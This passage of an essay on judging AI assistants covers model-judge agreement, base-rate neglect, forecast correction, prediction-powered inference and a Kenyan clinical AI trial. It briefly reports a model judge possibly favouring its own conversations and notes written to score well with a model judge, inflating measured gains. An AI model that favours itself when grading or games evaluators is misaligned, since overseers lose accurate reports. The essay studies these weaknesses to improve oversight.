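A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more sets of ratings. In the repeated runs, chance would have produced agreement about 56.5% of the time, so kappa is (0.883 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565), or 0.731. The judge's ratings were fairly consistent across runs.

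A judge can be consistent but wrong. On seven metrics about assistants intruding on users' planning, the judge failed all ten models in every conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the criteria and the verdicts before blaming the models. The judge also graded its own conversations as an assistant, and it and a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, had the two best overall scores. This doesn't prove favouritism, but running the same judge again could not reveal it. Comparing its verdicts with human experts' is a better check, although the experts often disagreed, most of all about whether an assistant had properly supported a user's learning.

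Even perfect agreement among experts would not show that their verdicts predict what happens to users. For example, every housing lawyer on a panel might approve a letter that makes landlords fight harder. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that they measure "behavioral proxies" and that a model might pass a test of supporting users' agency without making anyone more independent. Some trials have begun to compare such verdicts with what later happens to real users.

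Medical researchers had the same argument decades before AI assistants existed. In *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care*, McAuliffe found little reason to prefer outcome measures to assessments of what doctors did, because researchers had rarely tested whether outcomes were a valid measure of quality. But the validity of assessing what doctors did was also "virtually unknown", because studies of it had used inadequate methods.

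## The case for starting from the group and adjusting for the case

On the combined position, an overseer uses both the results of similar tenants and the transcript of this tenant's conversation. The overseer starts from the group's results and adjusts for the transcript only as far as the evaluator's past accuracy justifies. A rare, decisive fact in the transcript can override the group's results, but the evaluator must record the override so that somebody can check it later. The overseer also regularly compares the verdicts of human and AI evaluators with the outcomes of a random sample of users.

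### A forecast in five steps

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky worked out the basic rule for forecasters of any kind. Their 1977 paper *Intuitive Prediction* describes an editor who has read a novel and thinks that only one in twenty such books is more impressive. The editor will probably predict sales in the top 5%, which would be sensible only if first impressions predicted sales perfectly. If impressions and sales were unrelated, the best forecast for every book would be the average. Usually the best forecast lies between the two, and the worse the editor's record, the closer it lies to the average.

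Their procedure has five steps. Suppose the overseer wants to forecast what percentage of the rent arrears the tenant will have paid off in six months.

The first step is to choose a reference class. A broad class gives reliable statistics but may include very different cases, while a narrow one may be too small to show the full range of results. For the novel, Kahneman and Tversky lean towards books on the same topic over the author's own earlier books or all hardback novels. For the tenant, the class might be other tenants who used the assistant after receiving an eviction letter for unpaid rent.

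Next, the overseer finds the average and spread of outcomes in that class. Say these tenants paid off 30% of their arrears on average.

In the third step, an evaluator reads the transcript and makes an estimate from the details alone. This tenant has found a new job and asks sensible questions, so the evaluator guesses 70%.

The fourth step is to measure how well such estimates have predicted past outcomes, using the correlation r, which is 0 if the estimates were useless and 1 if they were perfect. If no records exist, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the evaluator could pick which of two cases would turn out better. If that share is p, r is roughly 2p − 1, so an evaluator who picks correctly 60% of the time has an r of about 0.2.

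The last step is to pull the estimate towards the class average:

forecast = class mean + r × (case estimate − class mean)

forecast = 30 + 0.2 × (70 − 30) = 38

In Kahneman and Tversky's example, the average book sells 4,000 copies. An expert who can pick the better seller from 80% of pairs predicts that one book will sell 12,000. That gives an r of 0.6, so the adjusted forecast is 8,800 copies, 60% of the way from the average to the expert's prediction.

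The shortcut for r is crude. If estimates and outcomes both follow bell curves, getting 80% of pairs right implies an r of about 0.81, which would raise the book forecast to nearly 10,500. An overseer with records of past estimates should calculate r from those. Kahneman and Tversky also warn against relying on the evaluator's own view of r, because people tend to overestimate in hindsight how predictable outcomes were.

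Reading the transcript narrows the range of likely outcomes only a little. Under standard assumptions, the range for one case is √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for the class. With an r of 0.4, it is still 92% as wide, which many of Kahneman and Tversky's students found hard to believe. With the tenant evaluator's r of 0.2, it is 98% as wide.

The formula assumes that the evaluator has matched the estimate to the impression, as the editor did. An evaluator who has already allowed for uncertainty would correct twice by using it. The overseer can check by comparing the share of similar cases that would have looked more promising with the share that turned out better than the estimate. If the two shares are about equal, the evaluator has not allowed for uncertainty.

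A more general complaint is that the procedure almost never predicts an exceptional result. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this, but replied that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many ordinary ones exceptional. They offered the procedure as a suggestion and acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated it.

The 38% is also a forecast of the tenant's outcome, not of the help's effect. Nobody can calculate r for individual effects, because nobody can observe them. A developer could instead forecast the effects of whole updates. The class mean would be the average effect of earlier updates in randomised trials, the case estimate would come from expert testers, and r would measure how well the testers' opinions had predicted past trial results. Building such a record would take dozens of trials, but with one, OpenAI would have known how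 much weight to give the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o.

### Broken legs

In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone sensible would drop the formula on learning that the professor had just broken a leg. A broken leg is easy to check and its consequence is obvious, but it is too rare to have appeared in the data behind the formula.

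Transcripts sometimes contain a "broken leg", a fact that should override the group's rate. Suppose half of similar tenants keep their homes, but this one mentions having already handed back the keys, so the evaluator puts the chance of keeping the home at zero. With an r of 0.2, the five-step procedure would give 50 + 0.2 × (0 − 50), or 40%, which is far too high. That r applies to the evaluator's ordinary impressions, and returned keys are much stronger evidence.

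People too often think a case is an exception. Probation officers in the American federal system use a tool that sorts people into four levels of risk, and they can override the level if they think it is wrong. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) examined 259,571 cases. Officers overrode the tool in 10.6% of them, nearly always to raise the level. To compare how well the original and new levels predicted arrest within two years, the researchers calculated the chance that a person who was later arrested had a higher level than one who wasn't, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Among people with overrides, the score was 0.67 for the original levels and 0.56 for the new ones.

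About half of those overrides came from policies on particular groups, mostly people with convictions for sex offences. Where officers used their own discretion, the fall in accuracy was smaller, from 0.67 to 0.63. Their most common reason was drug or alcohol problems, which were already part of the tool's score. Laurier and Guay's *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* found that staff overrode a similar tool for 32.5% of 597 young people in Québec, again with no gain in accuracy. Overrides that common are unlikely to rest mostly on rare facts like the broken leg.

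The American figures may understate the accuracy of the officers' overrides. A higher level brings closer supervision, which might prevent some crimes and so make a correct override look mistaken. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was the same under the original and adjusted levels, but it had to be the same, since both sets of levels describe the same people.

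Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used a better method to score overrides in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied judges in a large American city who decide, with an algorithm's advice, which defendants to release before trial. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released. But defendants came before strict or lenient judges almost at random, so the researchers could use the lenient judges' results to estimate how defendants detained by strict judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

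When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and said in a survey that they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm did not use. The less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race.

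A ban on overrides would have wasted the best judges' knowledge, so the overseer needs to find out whose overrides work. Each time reviewers override a group forecast, they can write down the fact they are relying on and a new forecast, before anyone knows the outcome. If y is 1 when the tenant keeps the home and 0 otherwise, g is the group forecast and o is the reviewer's, then

score = (y − g)² − (y − o)²

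A reviewer who lowers a tenant's forecast chance of keeping their home from 50% to 10% scores +0.24 if the tenant loses it and −0.56 if the tenant keeps it. The reviewer gains on average as long as fewer than 30% of such tenants keep their homes. A single reviewer may see a reason for adjustment such as returned keys only twice a year, so the overseer can also total the scores for each reason across reviewers.

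This scoring doesn't work when the overseer acts on the override. If the company finds the tenant a lawyer and the tenant stays, the reviewer's pessimistic forecast might still have been right about what would have happened without the lawyer. In such cases, the overseer can randomly assign conversations to reviewers and compare outcomes across each reviewer's whole caseload, much as Angelova and colleagues compared judges.

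### Correcting a model judge with a few hundred follow-ups

A model judge can grade every conversation, but it has no data on what happened to users afterward. Follow-up provides that data, usually for only a few users. Prediction-powered inference, which the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the judge's grades with the follow-up data.

Suppose a model judge decides that 80% of 10,000 users solved their problem. The overseer follows up 400 of them, chosen at random. The judge had marked 78% of these 400 as solved, but only 60% had actually solved their problem. The judge was 18 points too generous where the overseer could check, so the overseer takes 18 points off the figure for everyone:

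corrected estimate = 80 + (60 − 78) = 62%

We can write the same sum as 60 + (80 − 78). This resembles Kahneman and Tversky's formula because the overseer starts from measured outcomes and adjusts for how the judge assessed the other conversations. A later version of the method multiplies the adjustment by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is estimated from the data and is low when the judge is inaccurate. A weight of 0.5 would give 61%.

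Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, explains when the method is worth using and provides free software for it, called evalstats. If n is the number of users with a trusted result, N the number the judge has graded and r the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted results, then the follow-ups are worth as much as

n / [1 − r²(1 − n/N)]

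follow-ups without a judge. In the example, the judge wrongly passed at least 18 of every 100 users, so r² can't be higher than about 0.42. At best, then, the 400 follow-ups do the work of about 670. From simulations, Arawjo advises aiming for an r² of at least 0.4 and abandoning a judge that scores below 0.2. Arawjo's trusted results are human ratings, but downstream outcomes can take their place. A judge will probably match outcomes less closely than it matches people reading the same text, which would make it worth less.

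A test on real essays shows that AI scores can produce a false finding without the correction. Arawjo averaged six AI models' scores for 860 essays that students learning English had written on four topics. On a sample, these averages agreed well with human raters (kappa = 0.66). A standard test on the AI scores found a clear difference in quality between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained raters' scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had scored essays about being busy too high. When Arawjo applied the correction using 30 human-scored essays per topic, the false finding disappeared (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated this with 300 different random samples, and the corrected analysis produced a false finding in only 3.7% of them.

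The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with human raters. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scores, false findings were most common when agreement was around 0.8 to 0.9, which researchers often call almost perfect. A likely reason is that a consistent judge keeps repeating the same bias, which then looks like a real difference in a statistical test.

The most important condition is that the people followed up are a random sample. Suppose 47% of users solved their problem. The overseer invites 1,000 random users to a survey, and half of those who solved their problem reply, against 30% of the others. About 400 people will reply, and 60% of them will report success. The judge's verdicts on the 400 might look typical, so the overseer might not be able to detect the problem from the data. Arawjo also requires developers to exclude from the sample any conversations they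 used to tune the judge, because the judge will make unusually few mistakes on those. Arawjo recommends at least 30 trusted results for each group in a comparison, and evalstats does not report corrected results with fewer than 15.

To compare two versions of an assistant, the overseer has to follow up with users of both, because the judge may prefer one version's style. Arawjo built an artificial example in which a judge rewards long answers and a new version writes shorter, better ones. The new version was about 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but the judge scored it 0.08 points lower than the old one. After a person graded 15 answers from each version, the corrected estimate put the new version 1.43 points ahead. Over 60 repetitions, the correction changed the verdict about 63% of the time, so samples this small often fail to show which version is better.

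The method only corrects averages. The overseer learns that about 62% of users solved their problem, but not which of the judge's individual verdicts were wrong.

### Outcomes raise the alarm, transcripts explain it

In the hypothetical trial of the tenant assistant, the overseer read the transcripts to find out why tenants who rented from companies did no better. Under the combined position, overseers would do this routinely.

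The overseer first sets an alarm line for each group of users. Suppose 62% of tenants normally keep their homes and the overseer tracks 50 groups of 400. If the line is two standard errors below normal, at about 57%, roughly one group whose true rate is still normal will set off a false alarm in each round. If the line is three standard errors below, at about 55%, false alarms become rare. But a group whose true rate had dropped to 57% would then set off the alarm less than a fifth of the time, compared with about half the time under the first line. Reading transcripts after a false alarm does less harm than leaving a fault in place, so the overseer can use the more sensitive line.

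When an alarm goes off, reviewers need something to compare the bad group's transcripts with. Reviewers who know that these tenants lost their homes may also be too ready to find fault, because of outcome bias. The overseer can therefore mix in transcripts from groups that are doing well and hide which is which. If the assistant recommends a weak defence in 12 of 20 conversations from the bad group and 11 of 20 from the others, that defence probably doesn't explain the difference in outcomes.

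If an AI makes an error as plain as telling someone to ignore a court date, the developer should fix it the same day without waiting for an alarm. Such an error counts as a "broken leg", a fact about the case clear enough to override the group statistics.

### Does the evaluator's bias come back in?

Supporters of going by outcomes can object that they use group results to avoid evaluators' biases, and that any adjustment for the transcript brings those biases back. A measured r keeps their effect small. If confident prose leads the evaluator to overestimate a tenant's prospects by 20 points, an r of 0.2 raises the forecast by only 4 points.

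The overseer can remove an evaluator's general optimism altogether by comparing each estimate with the evaluator's own average:

forecast = class mean + r × (case estimate − evaluator's average estimate)

If the evaluator's guesses for such tenants average 50% but the true rate is 30%, a guess of 70% gives a forecast of 34% instead of the 38% from the original formula. Prediction-powered inference removes a judge's constant upward bias in the same way.

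Bias against particular people is harder to remove. An evaluator might underestimate tenants who write poor English by 20 points and judge everyone else fairly. The evaluator's forecasts would then average 4 points too low overall, and the overseer could not detect the bias from the overall r. The overseer would have to compare forecasts with outcomes for those tenants separately, which requires following up with enough of them.

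The objection is much stronger when evaluators choose their own weight. An evaluator who believes r is 0.6 when it is 0.2 will forecast 54% for the tenant instead of 38%. An override gives the evaluator's opinion full weight, so any prejudice behind that opinion also gets full weight in the decision, as may have happened with the bail judges who gave more weight to race. An overseer who can't measure r or score overrides would do better to rely on the group's results, except where the transcript contains a fact as plain as the returned keys.

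## Do other people's outcomes forecast better than case details?

An overseer who relies on group results when in doubt assumes that they predict outcomes better than an evaluator's reading of the case does. Psychologists and management researchers have tested this assumption with romantic dates, illnesses, careers and films. None of their experiments involved AI, and several were small or asked people to imagine the event. We can learn more from these experiments about how people misuse evidence than about how accurate an evaluator of AI transcripts would be.

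### The inside view and the outside view

Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team on a high school textbook about decision-making. He recalled in McKinsey Quarterly that each member wrote down how long a draft would take, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. The team's curriculum expert guessed much the same as everyone else. Kahneman then asked the expert how similar teams had fared. According to Collins in *The outside view*, the expert said that about 40% had never finished, and could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. The expert also rated this team slightly below average. The book took eight years, and nobody ever used it.

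Kahneman and Lovallo argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people tend to treat each problem as unique. They forecast from the plan in front of them (the inside view) and neglect statistics on past cases (the outside view), so their forecasts are usually too optimistic. The story about the textbook illustrates this well but is weak evidence, because Kahneman chose to tell it and the expert's figures came from memory.

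An evaluator who reads a transcript is likely to take the inside view. The tenant's conversation contains a plan for answering the eviction letter but little about what might stop the tenant from carrying it out.

### Base-rate neglect

The expert on the textbook team had to be asked for the base rate. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1972; journal version 1973) tested whether people use a base rate they have just read. They told 85 participants that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions and estimated the chance that each person was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who enjoyed carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

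Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the right relation between the two groups' answers:

odds of being an engineer = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds that someone is an engineer come from the mix of people, 30/70 for the first group and 70/30 for the second. The likelihood ratio is how much more often a description would fit an engineer than a lawyer. It is the same for both groups, so the second group's odds should be about 5.4 times the first group's, or (70/30) ÷ (30/70). If the first group put the chance at 50%, the second should have put it at about 84%. The actual averages across the five descriptions were 50% and 55%.

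The participants could use a base rate when they had nothing else. Asked how likely it was that a person they knew nothing about was an engineer, the two groups answered 30% and 70%. They also read about Dick, a married man of high ability whose colleagues liked him. The researchers had written this description to give no clue to Dick's profession, but after reading it both groups ignored the base rate and put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%.

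Warning people that the details were unreliable didn't help much either. In a related study, participants read sketches of ninth-grade boys and ranked nine fields by how likely each boy was to be studying them in graduate school. The researchers told one group that students like them got such predictions right about 55% of the time, and told another group 27%. The second group was less confident in its first choices, but its rankings were no closer to the base rates. Telling evaluators that transcripts are weak evidence may therefore make them less confident without changing their verdicts.

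Base rates matter just as much when an evaluator grades a transcript. Suppose that 20% of comparable users succeed. An evaluator predicts success for 80% of the users who will succeed, and also for 40% of those who will not. Out of 100 users:

| | Will succeed | Will not succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator predicts success | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Evaluator predicts failure | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

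Of the 48 users with a favourable verdict, 16 succeed, so a favourable verdict means a one-in-three chance of success. The odds formula gives the same answer: 20/80 × 80/40 = 1/2, or one success for every two failures. Someone who neglected the base rate might put the chance at 80%, because the evaluator recognises 80% of successes.

This evaluator is right about 64 users, while an overseer who predicted failure for everyone would be right about 80. The verdicts are still useful because they move a user's estimated chance of success from 20% up to 33% or down to 8%. An overseer who forecast with those figures would have an average squared error of 0.144, about a tenth lower than the 0.16 from giving everyone 20%.

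The same verdict also implies different chances of success in different groups. If 60% of users succeeded and the evaluator were just as accurate, a favourable verdict would mean a 75% chance of success. An overseer has to allow for this when comparing grades for tenants in an easy court with grades for tenants in a hard one.

### How common is the neglect?

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed the research and concluded that psychologists had overstated the fallacy, because people almost always use base rates to some extent. Even in the engineer experiment, the five-point gap between the groups was too large to attribute to chance. According to Koehler, people give base rates more weight when they learned them through experience, when they can think of them as frequencies, and when the rates are reliable and more informative than the case details.

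Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, questioned how participants pictured the engineer problem. The proportions, 30 and 70, are relevant only if somebody drew the descriptions at random. Participants were told this had happened, but those who pictured something else had less reason to use the numbers.

One reply to Koehler's article, *Physicians neglect base rates, and it matters* (1996), pointed to a study in which doctors ignored the base rate in a realistic case. It argued that doctors would still have a problem even if hints about frequencies improved their answers. Koehler (1996) responded in *Issues for the next generation of base rate research* that finding out when people give base rates more or less weight was more constructive than arguing about a general fallacy.

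A large replication may help with that. In an editor's decision titled *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, Rahal (2024) approved a plan by Chan and Feldman to repeat the 1973 studies online with 800 people. One reviewer mentioned inconsistent results from earlier attempts. The reviewer also worried that participants might learn from taking part in every study, and that they would already be well practiced. People in a sample the reviewer had recently drawn from the same recruitment site had completed an average of 2,194 studies.

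Koehler's conditions are a problem for unaided transcript grading, because evaluators seldom find out what happened to the users whose conversations they grade and so can't learn the base rate from experience. Telling them the outcomes afterwards might improve their later forecasts. Koehler also warned that base rates outside the laboratory are often ambiguous or unstable, so an evaluator may have good reason to distrust last year's success rate.

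### Asking someone who has been there

The researchers made up the proportions in the engineer experiment. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) tested whether knowing about another person's real experience helps people forecast their own feelings more accurately, a method they call surrogation. One of their two experiments was the speed-dating study.

National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes a study in which 33 female students each went on a five-minute date with one of eight men. Before the date, some saw the man's photograph and profile, and others saw only how much another student had enjoyed meeting him. After forecasting how much they would enjoy the date, the women saw whatever the other group had seen, so they all went into it with the same information. Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better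 than you do what you will like* (2009) reports that forecasts based on the other woman's rating had 49% less error than forecasts based on the photograph and profile. Afterwards, 75% of the women still thought the profile would have given the better forecast of the date they had just had, and 84% thought it would for a future date with someone else.

In the other experiment, 88 students wrote a story that a peer would supposedly use to sort them into one of three personality types. Half read descriptions of all three types and predicted how they would feel about each result. The other half learned only how one earlier student had felt after being told they were type C. The researchers then told everyone that they were type C, the sort of person whose partners usually leave for someone more suitable. Students who had seen the earlier student's reaction made forecasts with 63% less error.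 A separate group of 63 students, asked which information would help more, chose the descriptions by a wide margin.

These are large gains from small studies. Only 25 women made forecasts in the dating experiment, presumably because the other eight supplied the first rating of each man. That leaves about a dozen in each group. Every woman also saw the other student's rating before her date, which may have influenced how much she enjoyed the date and so made the rating more accurate.

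The rating may also have helped simply by showing roughly how enjoyable a five-minute date is. The women who relied on profiles enjoyed their dates more than they had expected, and a stranger's rating would have corrected that underestimate even if it contained no information about the particular man. An overseer gets the same correction from a base rate.

How much more a stranger can add depends on how alike people's reactions are. Let σ² be the variance of all the ratings, ρ the correlation between two women's ratings of the same man, and n the number of earlier ratings that a forecaster averages. If the forecaster simply adopts that average, then

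expected squared error = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (1 + 1/n)

If ρ is 0.3, copying one stranger gives an error of 1.4σ², which is worse than the σ² from predicting the general average for every man. Copying the average of ten strangers gives 0.77σ². Adding more strangers cannot bring the error below 0.7σ², because the remaining error comes from differences between the women, which only information about the person making the forecast can reduce. One stranger beats the general average only when ρ is above 0.5, so an overseer should trust a large group of past users much more readily than a single memorable case.

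Follow-up research supports surrogation but makes it look less powerful. A report on Grantome about the team's later work says that the results held in a Korean sample, and that friends' reactions were no more useful than strangers', though people expected them to be. *Predicting what we will like* (Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) concludes that people "sometimes" forecast better from a stranger's reaction than from a description. Gilbert worked on both projects. *Affective Forecasting* (Burkman, 2012), a thesis from another university, found that other people's reports made forecasts more accurate when participants had no information about the event itself.

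### What happens when people have both

Burkman's condition rarely holds in practice. Someone choosing a hotel sees pictures as well as reviews, and an evaluator who knows a group's success rate usually has the transcript too. In *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, Walsh and Ayton (2009) tested what people do when they have both kinds of information.

In the first study, 591 people, nearly all students, imagined that a doctor had just told them they had a chronic illness. They predicted how happy they would be after a year, on a scale from 1 to 9. Some read a description of kidney disease and dialysis. Some read only that ten people with the condition reported an average happiness of 6.5, a real figure from earlier research. A third group read both.

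| Information given | Average forecast | Distance from the patients' 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 3.83 | 2.67 |
| Description and patients' rating | 4.36 | 2.14 |
| Patients' rating only | 5.69 | 0.81 |

Adding the patients' rating to the description closed only a fifth of the gap. People who had just the rating came much closer, although they too expected to be less happy than the patients were.

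The respondents might have distrusted the rating because they already had ideas about kidney disease, so Walsh and Ayton invented an illness, piciloma. They told different people that patients' average happiness was 3, 5 or 7. Among people given no description of the illness, the average forecast was 1.9 points higher for those told 7 than for those told 3. The difference was only 0.8 points among people who also read a short description of its headaches and shivers. In another study, the happiness figure came from 1,000 patients instead of ten, but people gave it no more weight.

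An evaluator forecasts someone else's future, and people might be less likely to see another person as an exception. Walsh and Ayton tested this by asking some respondents about a partner or someone else close to them. These respondents used the patients' rating in much the same way as when they forecast for themselves. However, people may also see those close to them as exceptions, and an evaluator has no such tie to a user.

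None of the respondents in these studies fell ill, so Walsh and Ayton could measure accuracy only by assuming that they would have felt as the patients did. Students with an average age of 21 might take dialysis harder than the patients in the sample. That would justify some of their caution, but it is harder to justify treating a sample of 1,000 patients like a sample of ten.

If an overseer gives evaluators the transcript and the success rate together and asks for a single overall verdict, they will probably give the rate too little weight. The overseer can instead collect their verdict on the transcript first, then combine it with the rate by calculation, as in the example of the 100 users.

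### Formulas and similar cases

Psychologists have long studied that choice as clinical versus statistical prediction. In clinical prediction an expert weighs the facts of a case mentally, while in statistical prediction a formula fitted to past outcomes weighs them. The probation officers and most of the bail judges who overrode their tools were making clinical predictions, and they did worse than the formulas.

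Those results aren't evidence against using case details. The probation tool, for example, scored each person's own drug and alcohol problems, and used data from the group to set how much each fact counted. People can notice a relevant fact but weigh it badly, so an evaluator's reading of a case may be more useful as an input to a formula than as the final forecast.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested ways of using past cases in business. Their first study concerned private-equity investors, who buy stakes in companies that are not listed on a stock exchange. A whole reference class of comparable investments was a better basis for decisions than a few cases the investor already knew. An evaluator who remembers two similar tenants who won is like an investor relying on a few familiar cases. The tenants' outcomes are real, but they are few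 and may come to mind because they were unusual.

The second study forecast the revenue of films. Lovallo and colleagues compared existing methods with one they call similarity-based forecasting, which draws on a class of past cases but takes account of how closely each resembles the new one. It produced better forecasts than regression models, which estimate how much each feature, such as a film's budget, adds to the result. The simplest way to weight cases by similarity is

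forecast = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

where y is the outcome of each past case and s is its similarity to the new one. Suppose three earlier tenants paid off 10%, 40% and 60% of their arrears, and their similarity to the new tenant is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The plain average is 37%, but the weighted forecast is 49%, because the tenant most like the new one did best.

This is evidence for the combined position more than for going by outcomes alone, because the details of the new case decide which outcomes count most. However, an evaluator who supplies the similarity scores may be charmed by a tenant's confident messages and rate that tenant as most similar to those who succeeded. The overseer can guard against this by fixing the scoring method in advance and testing it on old cases with known outcomes. Very uneven scores also make the forecast depend on only a few people. In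 the example, one of the three tenants has nearly two-thirds of the weight.

### Disputes over the reference class

Before any tenants have used the assistant, its developer has to forecast from a reference class of tenants who got other help. In the Massachusetts trial, tenants whom a legal aid office offered full representation kept their homes about twice as often as those who got only a how-to session and help with forms. The developer could choose the first group and a critic the second, so both could take an outside view and still get the answer that suited them.

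*The Outside View isn't magic*, an essay on forecasting, calls this "reference class tennis". It suggests finding a model that explains the data, so that people argue about which features matter instead of which label fits. Here the obvious feature is whether somebody speaks for the tenant in court. An assistant that only drafts letters can't do that, so the critic's comparison is fairer. But choosing an outside view this way takes some inside knowledge, in this case of how legal help works.

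People who claim to be exceptions are sometimes right. Gilbert told Time that a first spouse would be a poor guide to life with Gilbert now, because people change between marriages, but then admitted that this objection was almost certainly the bias the experiments had found. An overseer faces the same difficulty when a developer says a new version of the assistant is too different for old results to apply. The developer may be right, but developers would say this about every version. One safeguard is to agree on the reference class, and on what counts as an exception, before anyone knows which choice gives the better result. Even then, honest people can disagree about who counts as similar.

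A deeper objection is that some cases have no useful precedents. In *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, Plato argues that life follows death just as waking follows sleep. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and doesn't light again. No record of past cases can settle which comparison is right. The opponent adds that engineers can land a spacecraft on the Moon on the first attempt because they calculate from parts they understand. On this account, the outside view, which forecasts from similar past cases, works best for tasks that people have done many times and tend to be too optimistic about, such as writing textbooks.

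Plato replies that people should trust detailed reasoning only where it has a record of success. This is a sensible rule for evaluators, and it is why their past estimates should be checked against outcomes. The rule helps little when an assistant files court papers by itself for the first time, because nobody has a record of judging such cases and nobody understands a housing dispute as precisely as engineers understand a rocket. The opponent in the dialogue accepts that sometimes neither view will give a good forecast. An overseer in that position can start with a small, closely supervised trial and use its results as the first reference class.

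### From forecasting outcomes to judging help

Two differences limit what these experiments can show about AI help. The first is that participants had few case details. A short personality sketch or a dating profile contains much less than a long conversation in which a tenant explains a dispute, and a housing lawyer judging that conversation would have more relevant knowledge than a student predicting a speed date. A good evaluator with a full transcript might forecast much better than these participants did. The experiments are stronger evidence that people overweight details than that details are uninformative.

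The other difference is that every forecast was of an outcome, such as a career, a feeling or a film's revenue, and none was of the effect of help on that outcome. An evaluator could forecast outcomes well and still be useless at judging the effect of help. In the earlier example of 100 users, suppose the overseer somehow knew how many in each group would have succeeded without the assistant.

| Evaluator's verdict | Users | Succeed with the assistant | Would succeed without it | Difference |
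|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 48 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Unfavourable | 52 | 4 | 1 | +3 |

Users whose conversations got favourable verdicts do have better prospects. In this invented case, though, they are organised people who would have done just as well alone, and the assistant makes a difference only in conversations that the evaluator marked down. A base rate has the same weakness, since the 20% figure doesn't show that 17% would have succeeded anyway. An overseer who used either the verdicts or the success rate to decide who should have the assistant would offer it first to the people who gained nothing from it.

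## Do good transcripts mean better outcomes?

Some recent studies of AI help test evaluators more directly than the experiments on speed dates and films, because the researchers both graded the help and measured a result. A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant needs to know whether the version with better grades leaves users better off, while someone monitoring a single assistant needs to know whether its better-graded conversations are the ones that end well. An evaluator could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

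### Better medical records in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients usually see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma instead of a doctor's degree. In January 2025 the company introduced a new version of AI Consult, a tool in its electronic records that sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a green, yellow or red signal and a comment. Officers must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

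Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda had given the tool to a random half of the officers in each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors, who knew nothing about the tool, read the records of 5,666 visits and scored them from 1 to 5, where 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. After a month to get used to the tool, officers who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, by the panel's ratings.

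Patients reported much smaller differences. Penda phoned them eight days after the visit and reached just under 40%. Of those whose officer had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

Even without AI, the doctors found treatment errors far more often than patients reported no improvement. According to Korom and colleagues, the tool prevented one treatment error in every 14 visits. This was a 13% reduction, so the doctors must have found meaningful errors in about 57% of the treatment plans written without the tool. Yet more than 95% of the patients who answered the phone felt better. Many of the errors probably made no difference to how the patient felt a week later. For example, prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic is an error because it encourages resistant bacteria, but the patient may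 recover just as fast.

Counting each patient who sought care elsewhere as a failure would even have rewarded bad prescribing. When the doctors judged that an officer had prescribed inappropriate medicine, 7.9% of patients later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of patients who had received only appropriate medicine. Korom and colleagues suspect that patients stayed away from other clinics when they got the medicine they wanted, whether or not they needed it.

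The researchers also gave the doctors' instructions to two AI models and had them grade the records.

| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | Doctors | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

Pairs of doctors often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29. The models agreed with the doctors slightly more than the doctors agreed with one another, which is enough to pass the usual test of a model judge. But the models' estimate of the fall in treatment errors was at least 50% larger than the doctors'. One explanation Korom and colleagues offer is that officers had learned to write notes that scored well with a language model, and such notes would also score well with a model judge.

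The doctors may have had the same problem to a lesser degree. They saw only the record, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so the same examination could have looked more thorough when an officer had the tool. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff were among the authors.

### The trial that followed the patients

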